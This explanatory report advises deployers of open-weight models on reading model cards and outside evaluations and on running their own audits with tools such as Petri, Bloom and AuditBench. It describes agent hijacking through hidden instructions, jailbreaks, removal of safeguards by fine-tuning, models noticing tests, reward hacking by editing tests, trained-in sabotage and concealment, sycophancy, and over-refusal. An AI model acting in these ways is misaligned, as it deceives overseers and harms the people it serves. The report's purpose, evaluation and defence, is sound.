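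The 100 model cards had 947 different section names, and usage information appeared under 97 of them. An insurer comparing twenty models therefore can't look for usage information under the same heading in each card.

A detailed card can also be wrong. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) retested 500 models that classify the sentiment of text and found that about 88% of their developers had overstated performance in the card. Some of the gap between reported and retested performance may be innocent, because a model usually does better on test data that resembles its training data.

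### A thin card and a full card

Suppose the council in north Wales wants an assistant to help residents with housing applications, and some residents will exchange forty messages with it in Welsh. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers of generative AI models and published anonymised, shortened versions of some of the developers' model cards. The table compares what the council could learn from a thin card and a full one.

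| The council's question | Thin card | Full card |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer test the model in Welsh? | No information | No information |
| Does its behaviour change during a conversation? | No information | Repeated attempts or leading conversations can draw out hasty, stereotyped conclusions |
| Which tests could the council repeat? | None | Tests for bias, with some prompts and a description of the method |
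| What does the model get wrong? | It may be biased, "as with all large language models" | It offers medical diagnoses on request, states false information and repeats stereotypes |

The thin card consists of a short description, a warning that the model is unsuitable for under-18s, the number of training datasets, sample code, a licence and one sentence about bias. The full card describes a model that accepts images as well as text. Its developers showed the model pictures of people, asked it to write a résumé, a dating profile or an account of an arrest for each, and compared the results by gender and race.

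Those bias tests are of little use for a housing application, but the finding about leading conversations gives the council a useful starting point for its own test, and the thin card offers nothing similar. The council could write a conversation in which a resident keeps pushing for a particular answer, run it in English and in Welsh, and see whether the model gives in sooner in one language.

Neither card mentions Welsh or gives a reason for leaving it out. The developer may never have tested in Welsh, or may have done so and omitted a poor result. One sentence stating that the developer tested only in English would remove this ambiguity, and the safety card that Chae and colleagues propose has a tick-box for untested languages.

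### Safety statements too general to test

Chae and colleagues criticise developers for warnings such as "may generate harmful content", which give no test method, no observed failures and no conditions under which safety gets worse. Such a warning is true of every language model, so no test could prove it wrong and it can't help a deployer choose between two models.

A useful statement would specify the input, what counts as a failure and how often the model failed. For example, a developer might report that the model gave wrong advice about eligibility in 30 of 500 Welsh conversations and 10 of 500 English ones, each forty messages long. The council could repeat that test and would know before deployment that the Welsh service needed more checking.

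The interviews by Tang and colleagues help explain why developers write general warnings instead. One developer tested for bias with a standard dataset because it was easy to add to the code, but did not test for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) because few companies used benchmarks for them. Another said he would pick whichever factor was "the easiest and most quantifiable to document". A third developer's team knew its model hallucinated but had no systematic way to measure which kinds of errors it made or how often, so its documentation could only warn users in general terms.

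A deployer shouldn't assume that the risks in a model card are the largest ones. They may just be the easiest to measure, and edge cases are usually hard to measure.

Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to be vague. One interviewee asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. General warnings may offer some legal protection. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89% of the limitations sections on the 100 most popular cards, compared with 12% of limitations sections across all cards.

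### Undisclosed heritage

The other failure Chae and colleagues single out is undisclosed model heritage. If a developer doesn't name the earlier models it drew on, a deployer can't tell whether, for example, the new model's refusals come from that developer's choices or from another company's model.

Hugging Face's structured data has a base-model field for models that have been fine-tuned, quantized, merged from others, or extended with an adapter (a small set of added weights). The field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. Some of those may have been trained from scratch, but readers can't tell from an empty field whether a model has no parent or its developers left the parent out.

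A deployer can sometimes find the parent model elsewhere in the release. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives examples of models whose parent is named only in the card's structured data and others whose parent is named only in the configuration file, so a deployer may need to check both.

The modelDNA tool samples a model's weights and compares them with a reference database to estimate whether the model descends from another. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's weights. Distillation copies no weights, so the tool would not detect it. Hugging Face's base-model field also has no category for distillation, or for a model that learned from another model's scores. Deployers depend on the developer to disclose these links.

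Suppose researchers discover that a popular model treats any quoted refusal as a current one. The insurer uses a different model, but that model's developer trained it on 200,000 practice letters written by the popular one, so it may have learned the same fault. If the model card doesn't mention the practice letters, the insurer has no reason to think the discovery applies to its own model.

A parent model's safety results may not hold for the new model, even if the new model's card names the parent. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parents to produce toxic content. A developer that copies the safety section from the parent's card could therefore badly mislead deployers.

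### Whether cards make a difference

Popular models tend to have better cards, at least across Hugging Face as a whole. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the cards of the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher for quality than those of the 1,000 least downloaded.

The relationship disappears among the most popular models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz ranked models by how many words their cards shared with a draft documentation standard, then compared that ranking with the models' ranking by downloads. The correlation was 0.33 for 92 models with fewer than 100,000 downloads, so one ranking accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. For the most popular models, the correlation was −0.04. There was also no relationship in Chae's top 500.

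However, Bajcsy and Keyrouz's word counts may be unreliable. They list "number" and "base" among the words that appear in none of the 1.58 million cards they processed, which is almost certainly a counting error.

None of these correlations shows that a good card attracts users. A well-funded developer can afford both a better model and a better card. A popular model gets more questions, which may prompt its developer to add answers to the card. Careful teams may also do several things well, and Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found a strong association between documenting risks and evaluating models in 7,902 Hugging Face projects.

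Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether model cards affect downloads or are only correlated with them. They chose 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a card of about 600 words for each. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the cards were added. They made the same comparison for 92 similar models that got no new card, because downloads across the site rise and fall for other reasons.

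The team added the cards in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November in 2022, within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models went through it too. The experiment is some evidence that a card can raise downloads, but the two batches' results differ too much to establish how large the effect is or how often it occurs.

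Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people had read the cards or used the models more safely, since a new card might make a model easier to find. None of these studies measured whether deployers with fuller cards had fewer failures.

Evidence about who reads cards is mixed. In a Hugging Face user study, readers named the section on bias, risks and limitations second most often when reporting which section they looked at first. Writers found it the hardest to write. The developers interviewed by Tang and colleagues doubted that anyone read it. One had documented ethical issues at length and never received any feedback, while another said that his users skipped the documentation and asked questions on Discord. A third preferred trying a model out to reading a long page about it. These are impressions from 17 people in the US and Europe, and readers who find what they need may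 have no reason to write to the developer.

### Cards written by software

Language models can write cards for developers who lack the time. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested a system that drafts a card from a model's files and any associated research paper. Of the cards generated for 48 models, 26 were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The system was weaker on caveats and recommendations, which require judgement.

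This was a favourable test because all 48 models were popular and already had cards of at least 1,000 words. Their papers improved the results more than any other input did, and many of the roughly 750,000 models without a card probably have no paper either.

Software is more dependable at reorganizing existing cards. Toma and colleagues also had a language model rearrange the same 48 cards into a standard set of sections. The median card lost 4.5% of its individual facts, and only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced material. Rearranging cards this way would help with the 97 names for usage information, but a deployer should still check the original card, because the missing facts could include the limitation that matters to it.

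*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark of 2,541 card-writing tasks and reports a trade-off between filling in more fields and staying faithful to the sources. Three language models separately drafted each card while the benchmark was being built. Their drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained so little about them.

Automated documentation works best when software records a fact as it happens. In Liang's sample, 639 cards have an environmental section, and 542 of those sections appear to come from tools that tracked emissions during training and generated the text. A testing tool could add its results to a card in the same way, but the results would cover an unusual situation, such as a long conversation in Welsh, only if someone had included it in the test.

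## What published and independent evaluations establish

A test score only records how one version of a model did on one set of inputs, in one configuration, under one scoring rule, though model cards tend to present it as a fixed property of the model, like its size. A deployer's version, inputs, configuration and scoring rule may all differ from the tester's.

Suppose a developer reports that its model sends 96% of customer letters to the right team, and the home insurer wants to rely on that figure.

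| What the score depends on | The developer's test | The insurer's use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The original weights at 16 bits | A 4-bit copy, fine-tuned on old claims |
| Inputs | 1,000 short letters in English | Long letters that quote other letters |
| Configuration | The developer's prompt, with plain text output | The insurer's prompt, with tool calls |
| Scoring rule | One point for each correct team | A wrongly refused claim matters far more than a slow one |

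A score of 96% on a test of 1,000 letters means 40 mistakes. The score is the same whether the model sent those 40 letters to a neighbouring team, which delays them by a day, or filed them as refused, which could leave a family in a flooded house without money.

Small configuration changes can affect scores even on standard tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives an example. CAISI ran the maths tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, the same weights scored 5–10% lower on the same questions.

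The choice of inputs can matter much more. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. In Moonshot's own test, which used flaws in other software and included hints, K3 achieved it for a third of the flaws. Both results can be correct, but either one alone gives a poor idea of what K3 can do.

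The model version is the easiest of the four to hold constant, because downloaded weights don't change. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) recommends open-weight models for research partly because anyone can repeat a test on the identical version. But developers replace their models quickly, and by October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed results for GLM 5.3. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card with a warning that its results "apply only to this specific release and checkpoint". A checkpoint is one saved copy of the weights.

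### Tests on modified models

People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so tests run only on the original release cannot show what a modified copy would do.

Deployers also modify models for ordinary reasons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on its old claims, it should repeat the safety tests that matter to it.

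Few developers test for the risks specific to open weights. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, miss these risks. Their review for the research organisation RAND proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) to fill the gap, and examines the evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most (at least 19) met none.

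Those counts describe how developers evaluate their models, not how the models behave. A model family that met none of the four could still be safe for the insurer's purposes, but the insurer would have less evidence of that.

Casper and colleagues examined what developers report in more detail, reading the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, reported tests on a deliberately modified version. Some of the others may have run such tests without publishing them. Both reviews found that tests designed for open weights are rare, but they are not fully independent because Stephen Casper worked on both.

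OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to see whether it could become dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold in any of those areas. OpenAI also found that existing open models nearly matched the modified model on most of the biology tests.

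METR (2025), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. Models had beaten the comparison baselines on three of the four biology tests, so the judgement depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. METR asked for extra checks on that test. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed the six most urgent.

An outside review of this kind is valuable because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether its own model had passed. But the tests concern attackers who want to cause serious harm, so they don't show whether a copy fine-tuned on claims letters would start inventing policy rules.

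### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

The developer also chooses which benchmarks to publish, and that choice can make a model look much closer to its rivals. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old.

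CAISI committed in advance to a list of nine benchmarks, so it could not drop tests on which V4 did well. Two of the nine used questions that were not public. The table shows results for four.

| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Yes | 74% | 73% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 44% | 41% | 60% |
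| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | No result | 63% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | Yes | 97% | 90% | 92% |

V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test and 16 points behind on PortBench, the private one. GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, with gaps of six and 19 points. Either both models had seen some of the public questions in training, or PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones more clearly. Keeping a test private prevents memorised answers from inflating its scores, but a wider gap on that test doesn't by itself show that memorised answers inflated the scores on a public one.

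The eight-month lag comes from a statistical model first developed for school exams. It gives each AI model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the probability of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

CAISI fits these values to the results and rescales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus has

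$$10^{199/400} \approx 3.1$$

times the odds. If V4 solves a certain task half the time, Opus should solve it about 76% of the time.

This calculation assumes that Opus has the same advantage on every task, but V4 scored higher than Opus on all three maths tests. The overall lag therefore depends on which subjects are tested and how they are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and maths, none of which is much like reading customers' letters. A deployer whose work resembles the maths tests could reasonably prefer V4 despite its average lag.

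CAISI's cost comparison has similar limits. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI used the developers' token prices and counted only tasks that both models solved. A deployer also pays for failed attempts, and one that runs the weights itself pays for hardware rather than tokens.

Before relying on its own results, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out faults in its setup. The insurer could do the same with one published benchmark before it tests any letters. If its score is far lower than the developer's, it should first look for a fault in how it is serving the model.

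### What a model refuses

How cautious GLM-5.2 looks depends on how the tester words the request. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them both with and without a public jailbreak, chosen as the most effective of 30. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software, even though each task could run to 300 messages.

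The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports a more extreme result from the safety nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

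CAISI suggests that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the request isn't framed as openly malicious. That would explain much of the difference between the two evaluators' results, although their tasks differed in other ways too. A deployer can't treat a refusal rate as a general measure of caution without knowing how the tester worded the requests.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models, Claude and GPT, with their companies' external filters on, as ordinary customers get them. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a company that downloads the weights would get it. This comparison is fair for a deployer choosing between the products as supplied, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. A deployer can also add its own filter to GLM-5.2.

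For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' external filters so that refusals would not lower their scores. The capability and safeguard results for those models therefore come from different configurations. A bank searching its own software for flaws might get less help from the public version than the capability scores suggest.

The scoring rules limit what the biology results can show. CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. Long, confident answers would therefore count against a model even if they were useless. Jailbreaks could also make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed part of their effect.

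Refusing is not always safer for a deployer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. By contrast, The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The insurer needs a model that will read a letter about suspected arson and file it normally. Neither evaluator's results on malicious requests show whether GLM-5.2 would do that.

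### Instructions hidden in a document

CAISI's hijacking tests are closer to the insurer's work. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads as part of its task. A claimant could, for example, use tiny print to tell the model to mark the claim as approved.

CAISI built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and gave each model tools to work with them. It planted instructions for four harmful tasks an attacker might want done in each of these three places, making 12 combinations of task and location. For each model and combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most successful, and measured its success rate on a separate set. Using a separate set matters because the attack that did best on the first set may have done so partly by luck.

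GLM-5.2 was never hijacked in this test. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, and repeated the search five times. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This harder test used only one harmful task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

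This is good evidence for putting GLM-5.2 on a shortlist, but weaker evidence that the insurer's own system would be safe. That is because a persistent attacker can adapt to the model, and the insurer's prompt, tools and documents differ from CAISI's. The insurer could plant harmless instructions in a few hundred of its own test letters and count how often the model follows them.

### Averages and single successes

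Kimi K3's average score on a simulated cyberattack leaves out much about its performance. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which K3 attacked a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

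K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, which its average of 17 does not show. For a company with a weakly defended network, that one success matters more than the average. If the institutes had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing that success.

The result still doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-defended company. K3 started with access to the simulated network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The network's designers had also built in a route for an attacker to find.

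The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They published it on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release K3's weights. They could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, which did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, so K3's weak results in July are a poor guide to how well K3.1 Pro can hack.

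Even repeated tests of the same model by the same organisation can produce different scores. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the V8 test in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own report earlier that month, with a standard error of 0.9 points. CAISI does not explain the difference. A deployer should therefore be wary of ranking two models on a gap of a few points, especially if the scores come from different reports.

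### Whose questions the evaluators answer

CAISI is part of the US government, and its reports focus on national security, covering hacking, biology and how far Chinese models are behind American ones. It has a stake in the results, as the commerce secretary's earlier boast showed, but it publishes enough about its setup for others to check much of its work. Outsiders cannot exactly repeat its private tests, however, because CAISI keeps the questions secret.

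CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers at 8-bit precision, the precision Z.ai appeared to use for its customers. It did not test Z.ai's service, other hosts or copies with the built-in safeguards removed. It warns that results from hosted services may differ, especially on security and safeguards. In its V4 evaluation, CAISI reported on capability and cost but not on refusals or hijacking.

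The UK institute also serves a government concerned with security, and the joint assessment of K3 covered only hacking. SaferAI exists to reduce risks from AI. Its head, Henry Papadatos, argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and SaferAI's finding on GLM-5.2 supports his view. That match is a reason to look for the full task list, but not to dismiss the result, which partly agrees with CAISI's.

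Developers have the most obvious interest in good results, and they can leave out whole subjects. Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so without outside evaluators a deployer would have had no figures on these subjects.

Deployers can't count on a government having tested the model they use. MacCarthy reported in August 2026 that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Outside evaluators concentrate on the largest new models, but most downloads are of small ones. The council in north Wales, which runs a small model on one machine, may find no independent evaluation of it, and is very unlikely to find one in Welsh.

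### What evaluators still can't do

There is no standard way to test a modified model. Casper and colleagues report that most research is on fine-tuning, although merging models, removing some of their weights and quantizing them can also impair safety. Testing every combination is impractical, and researchers don't yet know which ones they can safely skip. New models also appear faster than anyone can test them. A deployer that quantizes a model and then fine-tunes it may have created a combination that no evaluator has examined.

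*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests can't yet prove that a model lacks a harmful behaviour, and that the worst behaviour found in a test is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Ordinary tests are especially likely to miss rare failures.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively agreeable, to the point of affirming some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, but the company noticed it after release and went back to an earlier version. With an open-weight model, each deployer would have to learn of the fault and replace its own copy.

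Models can now often detect tests, which makes good results harder to trust. An artificial scenario with a villain and a convenient set of hacking tools may look nothing like real work. The insurer has an advantage because it can test with real letters in the format the model will receive in use.

### How to read a result

A deployer can start by rewriting the result as a sentence that includes the model version, inputs, configuration and scoring rule. For example, "GLM-5.2 resists hijacking" becomes "The 8-bit GLM-5.2 weights, running in CAISI's simulated office with Z.ai's recommended settings, never carried out an attacker's task when CAISI used the best of 31 public attacks." If the evaluator has not published one of these four parts, the deployer should treat that part as unknown rather than assume it matches their own use.

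The deployer then marks each part that differs from its own use. If a difference could change the result, the deployer needs its own test with that part changed to match its use. The table applies this method to some of the results above.

| Result | What a deployer can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests | The best American models were stronger on CAISI's mix of difficult tasks | They would also file claims letters better |
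| GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests | It often refuses when a user states a harmful purpose | It would refuse the same work without the stated purpose, or accept a harmless letter about a crime |
| Public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 | Simply copying a known attack is unlikely to work in a similar setup | A new instruction written for the insurer's system would fail |
| Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts | K3 can sometimes break through a small, weakly defended network | It could do so against active defenders, or K3.1 Pro would do equally badly |

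Failures in an evaluation deserve more weight than passes. If an evaluator shows that a model obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, an insurer that uses the model to read letters should assume that its own copy might do the same until a test suggests otherwise. Finding no such failure in 500 emails is weaker evidence, because the insurer's letters may differ from those emails.

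## How deployers can search for behaviour nobody has listed

The insurer discovered the problem with quoted refusals only because its model misfiled a real claim. It could have found it earlier by adding a quoted refusal to some ordinary letters and checking whether the filing changed. The same method works for any feature that shouldn't affect the result, and it requires no special software.

### Changing one thing at a time

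The tester keeps the task fixed and changes one feature that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes more often than chance would explain, that feature is a trigger. CrowdStrike used this design when it varied the customer named in its coding requests to DeepSeek-R1. The insurer could start with six changes.

| Feature | Change to the letter or the system |
|---|---|
| Language | Translate the letter into Welsh |
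| Region | Replace an address in Leeds with one in Hull |
| Length | Add two pages of family history |
| Formatting | Remove all the paragraph breaks |
| Failed tool | Make the policy lookup fail once, then work on the second try |
| Contradictory document | Attach another insurer's old refusal |

None of these should change where the claim goes. A person should check the altered letters before the test, because a translator might leave out the date of the damage, which could make a different answer correct.

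Suppose the insurer picks 60 old letters and its staff agree on the correct filing for each. It prepares eight sets: the originals, one set for each of the six changes, and the originals again. It runs every letter five times, which makes

$$60 \times 8 \times 5 = 2{,}400$$

runs. At ten seconds each, they would take less than seven hours on one machine. The second set of originals shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

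The insurer counts a letter as misfiled if the model gets it wrong in at least three of the five runs. Suppose the model misfiles six of the 60 originals, and 16 of the same letters with an old refusal attached. Eleven letters went from right to wrong, and one went from wrong to right. If the attachment had no effect, each of those 12 switches would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 is

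$$\frac{2 \times (12 + 1)}{2^{12}} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The insurer is testing six changes, so it should divide the usual 5% threshold by six, which gives 0.83%. The result is below this threshold. If the two sets had contained different letters, the same totals of six and 16 would have given a probability of about 2%, which is above it. Pairing helps because some letters are hard in any version, and comparing versions of the same letter removes that source of variation.

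A test of this size detects only large effects. At least eight letters must switch, all in the same direction, to pass the threshold. A change that spoils one letter in twenty would probably not pass, so staff should read every letter that switched and retest any serious mistake on new letters. The design also misses problems that appear only when two changes occur together. Testing every combination of the six changes would require 64 versions and 19,200 runs.

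Deployers can also change something that should affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic placed models as agents in fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the companies' documents. The models' attempts to report it depended heavily on how much autonomy the system prompt gave them, but some models tried to report "wrongdoing" even when it was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The insurer could replace the other company's refusal with its own refusal of the same claim, which should change the filing. A model that never files anything as refused would pass the original test but fail this one.

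### Petri

One-feature tests depend on someone thinking of the feature. Automated auditing gives part of that task to a language model, the auditor, which questions the target (the model under test). A judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used tool for this, in October 2025. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, so that the tool would be independent of any AI lab.

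The user first writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. For example, the insurer might ask the auditor to play a claimant who encloses a relative's old refusal letter and gets upset when the assistant asks about it. The auditor makes a plan, writes a system prompt for the target and invents any tools the scenario needs. It then talks to the target as the claimant and makes up a result whenever the target calls a tool. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach.

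The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each listed behaviour, with a written justification that cites particular messages. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns. A full run typically takes a few hours and costs a lot in model fees. Its most useful output is a ranked set of transcripts for people to read.

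Petri's scores are hard to interpret alone because they depend on the mix of seeds. If half the seeds tempt a model to lie, its average deception score will be higher than if only a tenth do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls that mix "largely arbitrary" and advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

Targets also often notice that they are in a test. Version 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic rewrote many of the seeds. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. They also made several models appear to take less drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that some targets had overlooked the bait, which was now less obvious. A lower score can therefore mean that the model never reached the situation the test was about.

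Meridian Labs' add-on, *Petri Dish*, avoids some of the artificiality by running the target inside its real agent software. It supports three coding agents, so the insurer couldn't use it for claims letters without further work.

Reading the transcripts is important because automated auditors miss things. In one experiment, Anthropic audited three models set up to sabotage its work, along with some harmless ones. Working alone, its automated agent identified one of the three sabotaging models. A human auditor who also read some of the transcripts caught the other two.

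### Bloom

Petri looks for behaviour the user may not have expected, while Bloom measures one behaviour the user has already chosen. The insurer might choose "agrees with a customer's false claim about what the policy covers". *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model first expands the user's description of the behaviour into a detailed account, using any example transcripts the user supplies. It then invents scenarios that might produce the behaviour. An auditor acts out each scenario with the target model, and a judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 10.

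Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 and summarises which approaches worked. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates the scenarios and a scoring guide, lets the user edit the scenarios, and passes everything to Petri to run.

Bloom designs its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so that 12% does not predict how often the insurer's real customers would see it. The rate also depends on the auditor, the model that plays the customer. One test model had instructions to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. It scored only about one point above the normal model when GPT-5 was the auditor, but about six points above it with other auditors.

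The judge is reasonably reliable on the behaviours that Bloom's developers checked. On 40 transcripts that people had scored, the best judge model's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores. The developers had used that model's mistakes to refine the judge's instructions, so another model may do worse as the judge.

Bloom is a poor choice for the 60-letter test. Gupta and colleagues warn that it can't guarantee that two cases differ by exactly one word, and that its judge may be unable to determine whether an answer is correct. The insurer already knows the correct filing for each letter, so a few lines of code can score the answers.

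### How context changes what Petri finds

When an auditor has to invent a whole company, its audits are often recognisable as tests. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*). They showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. The judge picked the audit 4.6% of the time without the extra material and 32.8% of the time with it. The audits tested for reward hacking, which means meeting the letter of a task by cheating, for example by editing a test so that broken code passes. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often in the realistic audits as in the others.

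Later in 2026, a larger study found that the same kind of help can hide the behaviour. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 audit two targets, Grok 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran 20 audits for nearly every combination of auditor, target and material. The table shows the three judges' average scores for reward hacking, on a scale from 1 to 10.

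| Auditor and target | No extra material | With a codebase | With transcripts of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The codebase sharply lowered both scores that had room to fall. Transcripts from an existing reward-hacking benchmark raised all four scores, but most of that rise also appeared when auditors got only the benchmark's abstract. The auditors apparently learned more from a description of the cheating than from examples of how the target behaved.

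Slater and colleagues also reran the March study's scenarios with their own choice of models. A library of codebases lowered the scores in three of the four pairings, but the effect was not significant under the March study's yes-or-no scoring. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts consistently affected sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence) or obedience to harmful requests. So the suppression looks real for reward hacking with some models, but it is not a general rule.

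The lower score has two plausible explanations, with opposite consequences for a deployer. The code may confine the auditor to ordinary scenarios in which cheating is less tempting, so the audit misses a real fault. Or the target may behave better when the work looks real, in which case the lower score is closer to what customers would see. The scores don't show which is correct, so the insurer should run its seeds both with and without its real prompt and letters. It should also use at least two auditors, because even with no extra material, DeepSeek scored 1.7 with one auditor and 3.9 with the other.

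### AuditBench

It is hard to know what an audit of a real model missed, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through example conversations in some models and through invented documents describing it in others. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour. Covering every combination took 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

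An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran 16 investigations per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
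| User sampling, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
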